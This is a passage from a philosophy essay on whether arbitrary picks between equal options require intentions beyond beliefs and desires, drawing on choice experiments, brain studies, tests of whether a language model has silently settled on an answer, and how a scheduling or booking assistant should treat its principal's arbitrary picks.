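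That last possibility may be right. The same children took a test of how well they could hold a goal in mind in advance, instead of reacting to each distraction. Those who did better on it also went to the old dot more often (a correlation of 0.40). The researchers take this as a sign that commitment depends on attention. A reductionist can agree, because Sinhababu thinks that desires direct attention. Six-year-olds might then have better control of their attention than five-year-olds, without having a new kind of mental state.

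### The effort of making a new plan

The comparison program works out the best move from every square before it starts, so it needs no further planning after a drift. A person probably plans one route and has to plan another if she changes restaurants. She may dislike having to do this, and that dislike is an ordinary desire.

We can add this desire to the example from Experiment 1. Suppose that planning a new route is as unpleasant for the player as taking *r* extra steps. After the staged drift, she compares:

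carry on to the left restaurant: 9

switch to the right restaurant: 7 + *r*

If *r* is more than 2, she does better by carrying on. In Experiment 2a, the drift left the restaurants equally far away, so any *r* above zero is enough. A player who only maximises the satisfaction of her desires could therefore behave as most people did. The program's result of 0 out of 50 counts against the claim that people want only to reach a restaurant in few steps, but reductionists don't have to make that claim.

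Cheng and colleagues doubt that this explanation covers everything. The grids in Experiment 1 had no barriers, so planning a new route took little more than seeing that the other restaurant was to the right. They also cite an experiment by Chu and Schulz in which people chose between two kind acts, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one. Adults and children aged four to six tended to stay with their chosen act even after it became the harder one, although there was no route to plan. But someone who has chosen to help a particular kitten may then feel obligated to it, and choosing a restaurant on a grid creates no such obligation.

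People's choices at the fork are harder to explain as a way to save effort. If they took the branch to a single restaurant because it saved them from thinking about two, they should have liked it just as much at the start, when they had the most thinking left to do, but they avoided it then. The researchers also point out that noticing which branch leads where takes some effort, and a player who wanted to save effort could have taken either branch without looking.

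A reductionist who relies on effort faces a further difficulty. Carrying on saves a player effort only if she has already made a plan, and a follower of Bratman will say that a plan she is carrying out is what he means by an intention. The reductionist can reply that she has stored only a belief, such as that three steps up and five to the left will take her to a restaurant. That seems possible in the game. But she could have such a belief about each restaurant, so it would not explain why she carried on unless she had worked out only one route.

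People might keep to their first restaurant only to avoid planning another route. An experimenter could test this by having them learn both routes by heart before they pick. If they still kept to their first choice after a drift made the two options equal, they wouldn't be doing it to avoid planning. Cheng and colleagues propose a similar test that varies how much planning the task demands.

### Wanting to look consistent

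Players kept to their first pick much more often when they were with another person or believed they were. Cheng and colleagues found that 56 percent of players who were alone kept to their first restaurant. They then tried three other arrangements, with 50 people in each. When another person sat in the room reading a book, 86 percent of players kept to their first restaurant, although it was now the worse one. The figure was 92 percent when a second player steered another character on the same grid, and 88 percent when a program steered that character but the player believed a person was steering it.

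The person with the book wasn't playing and had been told not to watch. Her presence didn't make it harder to plan a new route or make the player's finger more likely to stay on the same key. It also didn't affect how efficiently people played in the nine earlier rounds. The natural explanation is that people don't like to look indecisive. This is a desire, and Mintoff includes it among the indirect effects that give people reasons to stick to a decision. So when people have company, much of their persistence seems to come from something the reductionist already accepts.

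The second player also influenced which restaurant people went to. The instructions said that the two players' tasks were independent and that both could go to the same restaurant. But people ended up at a different restaurant from the program in 70 percent of rounds, and pairs of people ended up at different restaurants in 66 percent. They seem to have treated a restaurant as taken once the other character had started towards it. This gave them a reason to prefer the other restaurant, so many of the rounds with two players were not really ties.

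Someone who is alone may also want to be consistent in her own eyes. If she wants to do what she settled on, her desire presupposes that she has settled on something, and the reductionist still has to say what settling is. She might instead want to finish what she has visibly started. That explanation works for the game, where the staged drift comes only after the player has moved towards one restaurant, but not for the man on the phone, who hasn't yet done anything that would look inconsistent if he went to B.

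In an earlier paper, *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022) proposed that people act as though someone were watching even when they are alone. They built a program that works this way. At first it has no destination and makes moves that are good for reaching either restaurant. Meanwhile, a simulated observer inside the program uses these moves to estimate how likely it is to be heading for each restaurant. Once one restaurant is rated sufficiently more likely than the other, the program adopts a destination, usually the likelier one, and ignores the reward for reaching the other restaurant. From then on it also favors squares that make its destination obvious to the observer.

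The researchers adjusted two settings so that the program's choices at the fork matched people's as closely as possible. The match was very good, but they were fitting only five averages, one for each distance to the fork. The program's behavior after the staged drift is more impressive, because they hadn't adjusted the settings to produce it. With the same settings, the program went back to its original restaurant in 90 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent for people.

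The program partly resembles two of the reductionist proposals. Like Chislenko's man with the dates, it continues its activity until one option stands out. Like the man in Sinhababu's account who notices that he is going to A and concludes that he will be there at five, it keeps to an option because of what its own behaviour suggests. But it commits itself by ceasing to count the reward for the other restaurant, which is as good as ever, rather than by changing a belief. The program could represent a player who temporarily stops wanting to go there, as a reductionist would have to say, or one who still wants to go but has ruled it out, as a follower of Bratman would say.

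Others can easily tell where people are heading, as we would expect if people try to make their destinations obvious. Cheng and colleagues ran an observer program on the recorded paths, and it identified people's destinations sooner than those of the reward-maximising program. In the 2022 paper, 60 volunteers watched recorded paths and guessed where each was leading. After eight steps, they gave the true destination an average probability of 0.73 for people's paths and 0.66 for the reward-maximising program's.

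But this may be only a by-product. Anyone who heads for one restaurant and takes a path that leads only there makes her goal easier to infer, whether or not she cares about that. Other people may still come to rely on it. *People Expect Others to Plan with Consistency to Intention* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which people expected others with conflicting desires to plan in line with their intentions.

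### Whether picking changes what people like

So far the reductionist has explained persistence by adding desires, such as the desire to avoid effort or to look consistent. Another possibility is that picking something makes a person like it more. If so, the man's desires for the two bookstores would no longer be equal when he puts down the phone, because settling on A would have raised his desire for A.

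In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate various items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate them again. They rated the one they had chosen higher than before and the other lower. The usual explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about having given up something as good as what they took, and relieve the discomfort by changing their opinion of the two.

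Chen and Risen pointed out that the same figures could appear even if nobody's liking had changed. Suppose a woman rates both Greece and Thailand 4 as holiday destinations, but ratings are imprecise, and her true liking is 4.3 for Greece and 3.7 for Thailand. If she has to choose, she will probably pick Greece. If her second ratings are more accurate, they will average 4.3 and 3.7, so Greece will seem to have gained 0.3 and Thailand to have lost 0.3, even though her choice only revealed a preference she already had.

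Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, avoided this problem by making people choose blind. Twenty-one people first rated 80 holiday destinations on a six-point scale for how happy they would be to spend next year's holiday there. The researchers then told them that the names of two destinations would flash on the screen too briefly to see, and that they should press a button for the one they preferred. In fact, only meaningless symbols appeared. After each press, the screen showed two destinations, usually ones the person had rated the same, and marked one as their choice. The person's existing preferences could not have influenced which one was marked.

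When people rated the destinations again, their ratings of the ones they had "chosen" rose slightly, and their ratings of the others didn't change. In two further experiments, a computer openly made the selection, and neither rating changed. *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice* (Egan, Bloom and Santos, 2010) had already reported a similar effect of blind choice in young children and capuchin monkeys, so the effect probably doesn't depend on much sophisticated reasoning.

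The effect was less than an eighth of a point on the six-point scale, and the contrast between chosen and rejected destinations fell just short of statistical significance. But in an exact tie, even an effect this small could be enough for Sinhababu to explain why the man looks for the bus to A. The change may also last. Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, still found a difference when people rated the destinations again two and a half to three years after choosing between them.

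The rise in liking can help the reductionist explain only what happens after the pick, because it is an effect of picking A and so cannot have caused the man to pick A at noon. A drift in desire, or some other cause, is still needed to explain the pick itself. Once he has picked A, though, the rise in liking could keep him with A when the drift reverses. That reversal was the weak point in Sinhababu's account.

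The blind-choice experiment is limited evidence about picking between equal options, because the people in it didn't know that they were picking. They believed that they had somehow registered the names and pressed the button for the one they preferred. They could therefore reasonably treat the result as evidence of what they liked, which Sharot and colleagues mention as a possible explanation of the effect. A shopper who takes the left of two equally good cans knows that she had no reason to prefer it, so her pick gives her no such evidence. The researchers expect people to become more committed even to an option chosen by tossing a coin or sticking a pin in a map, but they didn't test this in the experiment.

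The other reason is the size of the effect. If the players' desires for the two restaurants fluctuate, a tiny increase in one desire would make them return to their first restaurant only slightly more than half the time, but in Experiment 2a, 19 out of 20 returned to it. Either picking raises liking much more in the game than it did for holiday destinations, which is hard to believe when the options are two identical squares on a grid, or something else made most of the players stick with their first choice.

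### What happens in the brain before a pick

The first pick still needs a cause, which Bratman thought might have to be described at the level of the brain. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared brain activity before picks and before choices that had consequences. They showed people the names of two charities and asked them to press a button for one. In some trials, the charity they selected could receive $1,000 and the other nothing. In others, each would receive $500 whichever button they pressed, so even someone who cared a great deal about one of the charities had no reason to press one button rather than the other.

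The researchers found a readiness potential before the arbitrary presses but almost none before the presses that mattered. A readiness potential is a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain that often precedes a voluntary movement. They suggest that when a person has no reason to choose either option, random fluctuations in the brain accumulate until they reach a threshold and she moves, and that these fluctuations have much less influence when she does have a reason.

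If that is right, noise starts a pick in roughly the way it knocks a ball off a knife edge. This supports the view that people can settle a tie without first finding a trivial reason, which Davidson thought they needed. The noise could tip the balance between two desires or lead directly to an intention, and the experiment doesn't show which. Participants also pressed a button straight away, so its results apply more to the shopper than to the man who decides at noon where to go at five.

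Brain activity can also show that an apparent tie was not a real one. Sharot and colleagues cite an earlier study of theirs in which people chose between holiday destinations that they had rated the same on a six-point scale. Activity in the caudate nucleus, a brain region that tracks how much pleasure a person expects from something, predicted which one they would choose. This fits Leibniz's view that exact ties never occur, but the scale is coarse, and a person may like one destination somewhat more than another and still rate both a 4.

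The same worry applies to the restaurants, even though they were exactly equally far away. Some players may have a slight habit of going left. Such a player would go left at the start, and left again after a drift put her back in the middle, without sticking to her earlier choice. The researchers could check this by giving the same person the same grid several times. If she went to the same restaurant each time, her return to it after the drift would be little evidence of persistence. Such a habit wouldn't explain why players became so much more persistent when someone sat behind them with a book, but it might explain some of what players did when alone.

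### Testing a language model for an unstated pick

Researchers can rerun a language model from the moment just after it picked an option to see whether it does the same thing again, which they can't do with a human shopper. This lets them test directly whether the model has settled on something it hasn't written down.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a program normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a user asks the model to select one of two equally good cans, this draw determines the answer. The order in which she lists the cans, or the labels she gives them, can make one answer more likely. She can test for this by swapping the order or the labels and asking again. If the model usually names whichever can comes first, it is responding to position. In a true tie this is no worse than a shopper's habit of taking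 the can on the left, but it matters when the cans differ and the user wanted the model to compare them.

An experimenter can test whether a model's pick persists by asking it to think of a number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. A person can silently settle on seven. A model that replies only "I have one" has not written the number anywhere, so if it has picked a number, that number must be contained in the results of calculations it has already done on the conversation and will reuse in its next reply.

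The experimenter can make many copies of the conversation, all ending at "I have one", and ask each copy for the number. If the model had already settled on seven, nearly every copy should answer seven. If only 60 percent do, the number was still open when the model said it had one, and the draw settled it when the model replied. Agreement between the copies is not enough, because the model might say seven whenever anyone asks it for a number. So the experimenter should also ask the model to name a number straight away. She has evidence of an unstated pick only if those answers vary while the answers after "I have one" agree.

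The experimenter can also check with yes-or-no questions, asking some copies of the model whether the number is 1, others whether it is 2, and so on up to 10. If there is a settled number, the rates of yes answers to the ten questions should add up to about 1. If each question gets a yes only 2 percent of the time, the rates add up to 0.2, and the model usually would not answer yes for any number.

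Some models write out private reasoning before they reply. Such a model can write the number there and look it up later, if the system doesn't delete the reasoning between replies. The pick would then persist, as the man's would if he wrote "A" on his hand at noon. The note can control what the model says later, and the model can use it to work out whether the number is even. These are among the roles Bratman gives to intention. But the man would probably say he settled on A before he wrote it down.

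Without such a note, a model can seem to have a number in mind when it has none. In a game of twenty questions, it can keep its answers consistent and at the end name something that fits them all. A player who sees only one conversation can't tell whether the model chose an object at the start. If the experimenter makes several copies of the conversation after the tenth question, and the model names a cat in one, a fox in another and a rabbit in a third, then by that question it had narrowed down its options but not picked one.

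## What an observer can learn about a pick from preferences and behaviour

An experimenter can copy a language model's conversation and run it again, but someone who works for another person can go only by what that person wants and does. Suppose a software assistant keeps a manager's diary. She is the assistant's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. She has to meet a colleague next week, and eight time slots would suit her equally well. This morning she settled on Tuesday at ten and told nobody. The assistant has her exact ranking of every hour of the week, but it can't tell from that ranking which of the eight slots she chose.

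### Predicting a pick from perfect knowledge of preferences

From her ranking, the assistant can rule out every time except the eight tied ones, but it can't tell which of those she picked. If it draws one of the eight at random, it has a 1 in 8 chance of booking the time she picked. With n tied options, the chance is 1/n. This is true however she made her pick, because the assistant's draw is independent of it.

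We can also measure the information the assistant is missing, which no further detail about her preferences could supply. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the assistant considers n options equally likely, learning which one she picked gives it log₂ n bits. With eight possible times, that is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so three yes-or-no questions are enough to find her time if each one halves the list.

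Her picks may follow a pattern. Suppose she picks the earliest of the eight tied times on half of these occasions and spreads her other picks evenly over the remaining seven. An assistant that has noticed this can book the earliest time and match her pick half the time. It then learns only about 2.4 bits on average from hearing her pick. If she always picked the earliest time, the assistant would learn nothing new from hearing it. The assistant would be predicting her pick from habit rather than preference, since she would have been just as happy with any of the other times.

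The missing three bits don't refute the desire-belief reduction, because the manager has beliefs and desires besides her ranking. She probably believes she will meet her colleague on Tuesday at ten, and on Velleman's view that belief is her intention. The calculation does show a limit of a preference-following assistant, which acts only on its estimate of her ranking. If it breaks the tie at random, it will miss her pick seven times out of eight even when its estimate is perfect.

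### Mistaking a habit for a preference

In practice, an assistant has to infer what she prefers from what she does. The standard method is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The observer starts with a probability for each goal she might have. It multiplies each by the probability that someone with that goal would act as she did, then rescales the results to add up to 1. As Cheng and colleagues note, studies of how people infer one another's goals often use a Markov decision process to work out what someone with a given goal would do. Most of these studies assume that the person has only one goal, so an observer built this way would never conclude that she was picking between two.

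The observer also has to allow for people sometimes taking the worse option. A common rule comes from R. Duncan Luce, who also published the small-improvement argument for preferences. Every option has a positive weight, and a person chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total. If the weight is e raised to the option's value, and A is worth d more than B, then:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

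Let A be a meeting on Tuesday and B a meeting on Thursday. The assistant first thinks d is equally likely to be +1, 0 or −1, and then sees her book Tuesday.

| Value of Tuesday minus value of Thursday | Probability at the start | Chance of booking Tuesday | Probability after one Tuesday | Probability after five Tuesdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.333 | 0.731 | 0.487 | 0.865 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.129 |
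| −1 | 0.333 | 0.269 | 0.179 | 0.006 |

A single Tuesday booking raises the probability that she prefers Tuesday from 0.333 to 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.5 + 0.269) = 0.487. After five, it is about 0.86. If she is actually indifferent, but picked Tuesday the first time and has booked it out of habit ever since, the assistant will assign that high probability to a preference she doesn't have.

This mistake can leave her worse off. On average, the assistant now estimates that Tuesday is worth 0.86 more to her than Thursday. If a better room came free on Thursday, and the room was worth 0.5 to her, the assistant would still book Tuesday, leaving her 0.5 worse off than if it had booked Thursday.

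The assistant went wrong by treating the five bookings as five separate choices. If she chose once and then repeated herself, only the first booking is evidence of what she prefers, and the probability should have stayed at 0.487. Watching her for longer doesn't correct the error. After twenty Tuesdays in a row, the assistant would be more than 99.9 percent sure that d is +1, although someone with that preference would produce such a run only about once in 500 tries. A much stronger preference would explain the run well, but so would a habit, and the assistant can't distinguish them by counting Tuesdays.

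### Offering a small bonus

Danan's *Revealed preference and indifferent selection* describes a better test, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1954. The observer adds a small sum of money to the option the person hasn't been taking. She should now take that option if she is indifferent, however often she has taken the other one, but a small enough bonus shouldn't change her choice if she prefers the other one. Danan proves that an observer can recover her preferences from choices like these if, among other things, her preferences are continuous, meaning that a tiny change to an option never reverses a definite preference.

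The test works best on people whose choices are steady. If the manager were indifferent and chose by Luce's rule, a bonus worth 0.1 on Thursday would lower her chance of booking Tuesday only from 0.5 to 0.475, and an observer would need roughly 3,000 choices to detect the change reliably. But if she is indifferent and books Tuesday only out of habit, a single small bonus on Thursday could reveal her indifference.

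Unrankable options cause more trouble. Suppose a Tuesday meeting would leave her Thursday free for writing, whereas a Thursday meeting would let her collect her son from school on Tuesday. She can't rank these against each other, and a slightly better room wouldn't change that. If she also has a habit of booking Tuesday, she will behave as follows:

| The manager | No bonus | Small bonus on Tuesday | Small bonus on Thursday |
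|---|---|---|---|
| is indifferent, with a habit of booking Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Thursday |
| prefers Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| can't rank them, with a habit of booking Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday |

The last two rows are identical. Raising the bonus doesn't help much to distinguish the two cases, because a large enough bonus would change her choice in both. To find out that she can't rank the two days, the assistant needs some sign that she would be willing to take Thursday as things are.

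### Separating indifference from indecision

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer may be able to tell from a person's choices whether she is indifferent between two options or indecisive about them. They reject the view, common among economists, that the preferences people reveal by choosing must rank every pair of options. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, restate their test. A person is indifferent between two options only if she compares both in the same way with every third option. If she prefers either of them to the third, she must prefer both to it, and if she prefers the third to either of them, she must prefer it to both.

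The would-be lawyer fails this test. If she chose many times, she would always take law at $80,500 over law at $80,000, but she would take either legal job over music only some of the time. She is therefore indecisive between law and music.

Her choices break the usual consistency condition in economics, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If all three jobs were available, she would accept music or the better-paid legal job. She would also accept the worse-paid legal job if music were the only alternative, so the axiom requires her to accept it when all three are available. But she has no reason to, because she could do the same work for $500 more. Eliaz and Ok's weaker condition requires her to accept the worse-paid job from the three only if, for each job she does accept from them, she has been willing to take the worse-paid job when that one was available. She has never been willing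 to take it when the better-paid legal job was available, so her choices satisfy this condition.

To apply either condition, an observer must know every option a person would be willing to take, but a single choice reveals only one. Ok and Tserenjigmid use repeated choices, and count an option as acceptable if she takes it at least some of the time. This works only if she varies her choices. By their test, the manager who always books Tuesday counts as preferring Tuesday, even if she is only following a habit.

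The test can also make the opposite error and treat a preference as a tie. If someone takes x over y 99 percent of the time, y still counts as acceptable, and the two may come out as tied. Ok and Tserenjigmid think it more plausible that she prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake, although they admit that breaking ties mostly in favour of x would look the same. Or she may prefer x and try y now and then to see what it is like. They therefore hold that indifferent people must pass the test, but that passing doesn't prove indifference. Under Luce's rule, passing is no evidence of indifference, because every option has some chance of being taken and so everyone passes.

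Another approach is to let people choose more than one option. Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, showed 282 people 50 menus made from six pairs of £10 gift cards, and let them select as many pairs from each menu as they liked. At the end, each person received a reward from one menu drawn at random. Those who had selected everything on it got one of its pairs at random and their full cash payment. Those who had selected only some pairs could take one of those and keep the full payment, or take a different pair and lose money. Some participants could also put off choosing until the end, for a smaller loss.

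Under these rules, an indifferent person loses nothing by selecting everything, whereas someone with a favourite risks getting a worse pair. Someone who can't compare the pairs may prefer to pay and wait, although she will learn nothing more about them by waiting. The signals aren't perfect, because an indifferent person also loses nothing by selecting just one pair, and an indecisive person might select everything and let chance decide. Gerasimou therefore looked for the kind of preferences that best explained each person's choices across all the menus.

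A ranking explained the choices of 56 percent of participants well, with 35 percent fitting a complete ranking and 21 percent a ranking with gaps. Of the participants who fitted either kind, 72 percent had at least one tie, which is some evidence that ties are common, at least between gift cards. For nearly two-thirds of those with gaps, ties could also be distinguished from pairs they couldn't rank. People who chose more consistently also tended to choose faster, so an assistant might take a quick answer as a sign of a clear preference, though someone following a habit would probably answer quickly too.

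Putting off a choice can be informative even when people may select only one option. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, found that some people sometimes declined to choose but were consistent when they did choose. For most of them, the best explanation was that they chose when one option was better than the rest and deferred when they couldn't compare the options.

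A scheduling assistant could copy both designs by letting the manager mark every time that suits her and giving her a button for deciding later. It would learn a lot about her preferences but not her pick, because she could truthfully mark all eight times even after settling on Tuesday at ten.

### Models that keep a record of commitments

To represent her pick as well as her preferences, an assistant needs somewhere to store the pick. Belief-desire-intention systems, a family of AI designs that draws on Bratman's work, store intentions separately from beliefs and goals. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes one that starts with every future the agent believes possible, narrows these to the futures the agent wants to pursue, and then to those it is committed to bringing about.

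Rao and Georgeff's example is Phil, a politician who is sure to keep his seat in the House if he stands for it but could try for the Senate instead. He values the House seat at 200, winning the Senate race at 300 and losing it at 100. If his chance of winning is exactly one half, standing for the Senate is worth 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 100 = 200, the same as staying in the House. Their procedure turns the best plan or plans into intentions, so both plans would become intentions, and Phil would be committed to standing for one seat or the other without having settled which. This resembles the weaker version of Davidson's view, on which the man with the bookstores intends to go to both. A programmer can add a rule such as "take the first plan on the list", but that rule wouldn't come from Phil's values.

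The designer must decide how firmly an agent should keep to a plan once it has settled on one. In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed the idea of a persistent goal. An agent has one if it wants to bring something about, believes that this hasn't happened yet, and won't drop the goal until it believes that it has succeeded or that it can't. If the manager's meeting on Tuesday at ten is a persistent goal, a slightly better time on Thursday won't make her drop it. This is stricter than Bratman's account, which lets an agent reconsider when it gets relevant new information. Cohen and Levesque also allow a goal to depend on a further condition, such as the colleague still wanting to meet.

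van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, illustrate what can go wrong with a household robot called Bobby. The first version drops each task as soon as somebody gives it another, so its owner never gets his beer. A later version keeps to its schedule but can't rearrange it, so a long cleaning job at noon makes it miss its two o'clock shopping trip, and nobody gets dinner. The authors propose storing each intention as an action paired with a time, and keeping separate track of the beliefs that depend on it. If Bobby has money for either food or cleaning equipment and settles on food, it can expect to be able to cook later. If it then learns that it can't afford the food, it has to give up both the intention and that expectation.

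An inspector can read a pick directly from a record like this. The designers found it useful to store intentions separately, but that doesn't show that people do the same, and Sinhababu already accepts that machines could have intentions of another kind. Cano Córdoba (2025) points out in *Towards Responsible AI* that systems trained by machine learning don't store their intentions explicitly, so he infers them from the system's policy, which specifies what it would do in every situation.

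His method compares three probabilities of reaching an outcome: the highest that any policy could achieve, the lowest, and the one that the system's own policy achieves. The difference between the highest and the lowest measures how much the system can affect the outcome. The intention quotient measures how far towards the highest the system's policy comes:

intention quotient = (actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

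Suppose a delivery robot could have anywhere from a 0.1 to a 0.9 probability of reaching a room, and its policy gives it 0.7. The quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, which is fairly strong evidence that it was trying to get there. If the probability could vary only between 0.50 and 0.52, even a quotient of 1 would be weak evidence, because the robot could hardly have changed its chances. Cano Córdoba wants investigators to use the measure after accidents, for example to ask whether a self-driving car was trying to do what it did.

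The quotient doesn't distinguish a pick from a preference. A program that always goes to the left restaurant on Cheng and colleagues' grid has a quotient of 1 for that restaurant, whether it assigns that restaurant a higher value or assigns both the same value and breaks ties to the left.

An observer can separate these cases by improving the right restaurant slightly at two different moments. If the improvement comes before the program sets out, a program that was only breaking a tie will go right, but one that clearly prefers the left restaurant will still go left. The improvement can also come after the program has set off to the left, while both restaurants are still equally close and switching takes no extra effort. A program that goes right after the early improvement but keeps going left after the late one doesn't prefer the left restaurant. Something about having started towards that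 restaurant, or having settled on it, keeps the program going left.

The same test would work on the manager if the assistant could offer her the better room on Thursday both before and after she settled on a time. But it can't work on the policies for which Cano Córdoba defines his measure, because they have no memory. They always take the same action in the same situation, so they can keep to a pick only if the description of the situation includes that pick. He discusses extending the measure to policies with memory, which could act differently on the same square depending on where they had been heading.

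## Whether an assistant should treat an arbitrary pick as binding

An assistant doesn't have to guess what its principal has picked if she tells it. The manager needs to fly to Brussels, and flights at 9:00 and 9:05 have the same fare and the same sort of seat. The assistant knows that she doesn't care about the five minutes or any other difference between them. She glances at the list and says, "The 9:00."

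Nearly everyone would expect the assistant to book the 9:00. But the 9:05 would suit her just as well, so it is hard to say what reason the assistant has for booking the earlier one.

### Three ways to treat the same words

An evidence-only assistant uses her words only to estimate how she ranks the two flights. A cost-counting assistant also considers how booking the other flight would inconvenience her, such as by making her correct her calendar. Both are preference-following assistants, and they differ only in how much they include in the outcomes she ranks. A deferential assistant treats the fact that she said "the 9:00" as a reason to book it, regardless of the flight's merits. This reason is content-independent, because naming the 9:05 would have given the assistant an equally good reason to book that flight.

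The philosopher David Enoch similarly distinguishes ways of giving someone a reason. An adviser can point out a reason someone already had. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives his customers a new reason to buy less, but only by changing the facts they care about. Someone who makes a request wants the request itself to count as a reason.

The evidence-only assistant does well as long as it has some doubt about what she prefers. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that she is indifferent, a 5 percent chance that she prefers the 9:00 and a 5 percent chance that she prefers the 9:05. Any preference would be worth €5 to her. If she has one, she names the flight she prefers, and if she is indifferent, she is equally likely to name either. After she says "the 9:00", the chance that she prefers it is:

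(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0) = 0.10

The 9:00 is now worth €0.50 more to her on average, so the assistant books it. If it had started out 99 percent sure that she was indifferent, with the remaining doubt split evenly, the same calculation would give the 9:00 an advantage of only €0.05. If it is certain that she is indifferent, it learns nothing about her ranking from her words, so the advantage is zero and her words give it no reason to book the 9:00. If it breaks ties at random, it will book the 9:05 half the time.

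So the better this assistant knows her, the less it takes account of what she says. A programmer could tell it to break ties in favour of whichever flight she named, and she would then get the 9:00. But her ranking of the flights gives no more support to that rule than to one that favours the flight she didn't name.

A human secretary whose boss says "the 9:00" books it because her boss asked for it. One could object that no real assistant is ever certain that the boss is indifferent, and that in an exact tie the faintest doubt is enough to favor the option the boss named. That is true, but the chance that her boss secretly prefers the 9:00 isn't her reason for booking it.

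The assistant that weighs the trouble of switching can better explain why it should book the 9:00. The manager now expects to leave then, and if the assistant books the 9:05, she will have to notice the change and adjust to it. If she would pay even €0.20 to avoid that, the 9:00 is the better booking. But a capable assistant can remove most of the trouble by correcting her calendar and telling her at once, so this reason for keeping to her pick weakens as the assistant gets better at handling changes.

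### Changing the case

The table shows what each assistant would do in several versions of the case. In all of them, the evidence-only assistant is certain that she is indifferent between the flights at equal fares.

| What happens | Evidence-only assistant | Cost-counting assistant | Deferential assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says "the 9:00" | Books either | Books the 9:00 if the other would cost her any trouble | Books the 9:00 |
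| The 9:05 then becomes €2 cheaper | Books the 9:05 | Books the 9:05 unless the trouble outweighs €2 | Asks her, if it can |
| She has told a colleague | Books either | Books the 9:00 | Books the 9:00 |
| She decided but told nobody | Books either | Books either | Books either |
| She switches to the 9:05 for no reason | Books either | Books the 9:05 unless switching costs too much | Books the 9:05, after mentioning any fee |
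| She says "you pick" | Books either | Books either | Books either |

The assistants differ most clearly in the case of the fare cut. She now prefers the 9:05, but she picked the 9:00 when the fares were equal, and she may not have meant her instruction to cover a fare change. A deferential assistant can take her pick seriously and still ask whether she wants the cheaper flight. If it can't reach her before the fare goes up again, it has to decide how much weight to give her pick. Hardly anyone would want it to pass up a saving of €200, so her pick can give it a content-independent reason to book the 9:00 without giving it a conclusive one.

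When she has told a colleague, who has booked a seat on the 9:00 to go over some slides with her, the assistant has an ordinary reason to keep to it. This version therefore can't show whether her pick counts for anything by itself. (The evidence-only assistant ignores the colleague only because it ranks the flights and nothing else.)

Suppose a traveler likes the 9:00 and 9:05 flights to Brussels equally, decides on the 9:00, and tells nobody. An assistant that knows only her ranking has an even chance of matching her pick. If it books the 9:05, it hasn't disobeyed her, since she gave no instruction. But a thoughtful secretary who found "Brussels, 9:00" in the traveler's calendar would book that flight, although a note to oneself isn't an instruction. The designer of a deferential assistant has to decide whether it should defer to what she says or to what she has settled on. If the two conflict,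 as when she says "the 9:00" by a slip of the tongue but her calendar has the 9:05, the assistant should ask.

When she says, "Actually, make it the 9:05," and gives no reason, Bratman might think she governs her own life slightly less well than if she had kept to her plan. The assistant still shouldn't hold her to it. Her pick binds the assistant only until she withdraws it, and she can withdraw it as arbitrarily as she made it. So the assistant's reason to follow her pick probably doesn't come from a requirement on her to keep to it. If it did, the assistant would have a reason to resist when she changed her mind.

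### Wanting to be followed

A defender of preferences can reply that the evidence-only assistant has left out one of the manager's preferences. Besides wanting to get to Brussels, she wants people to act on her picks. Suppose each flight is worth €100 to her, and having her pick followed is worth another €3:

the 9:00: 100 + 3 = 103

the 9:05: 100

The assistant now has a reason to book the 9:00, even if it could switch flights without any trouble to her. When the 9:05 becomes €2 cheaper, its value rises only to 102, so the assistant still books the 9:00. If having her pick followed were worth only €1 to her, the assistant would book the 9:05. When she changes her mind, the bonus moves to the 9:05. On this view, the assistant needs a fuller list of her preferences but no notion of authority.

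This is a good reply. People often do mind when someone ignores a harmless request, and an assistant that leaves this out has misunderstood them. But she wants to get whichever flight she picks, so the assistant can't act on that preference until it knows which one that is. If she had said "the 9:05" instead, her preferences would have been the same, including the €3, but the assistant should have booked the other flight. Even with a complete list of those preferences, the assistant would still need a record of her pick to know which flight to book.

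The assistant can avoid two mistakes by storing what she picked separately from how much she likes each flight. Suppose a programmer instead had it raise the value of the 9:00 to €103 without recording why. This would work until she said, "Forget what I said, either is fine." The assistant would then have to subtract the €3, but it would have no record that this part of the value came from her pick. Before her next trip, it might also conclude that she likes to leave on the hour, much as an assistant can mistake a habit of booking Tuesdays for a preference.

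If someone asked her why she minded getting the 9:05, she would probably say that it was her trip and she had asked for the 9:00. If she minds because she thinks the choice was up to her, then her preference that people follow her pick depends on a belief about her authority, and that authority can't consist only of the preference.

The strength of a manager's preference for having her pick followed is also a poor measure of her authority over it. An easygoing manager might value having her pick followed at €0.10 and a touchy one at €50, but it would be odd to say that the touchy one has five hundred times as much say over her own ticket. Her brother might also care a great deal that she fly at 9:05, and the assistant rightly ignores him. A preference-following assistant ignores him only because its designer has decided whose preferences it serves, and that decision doesn't follow from anyone's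 ranking of the flights.

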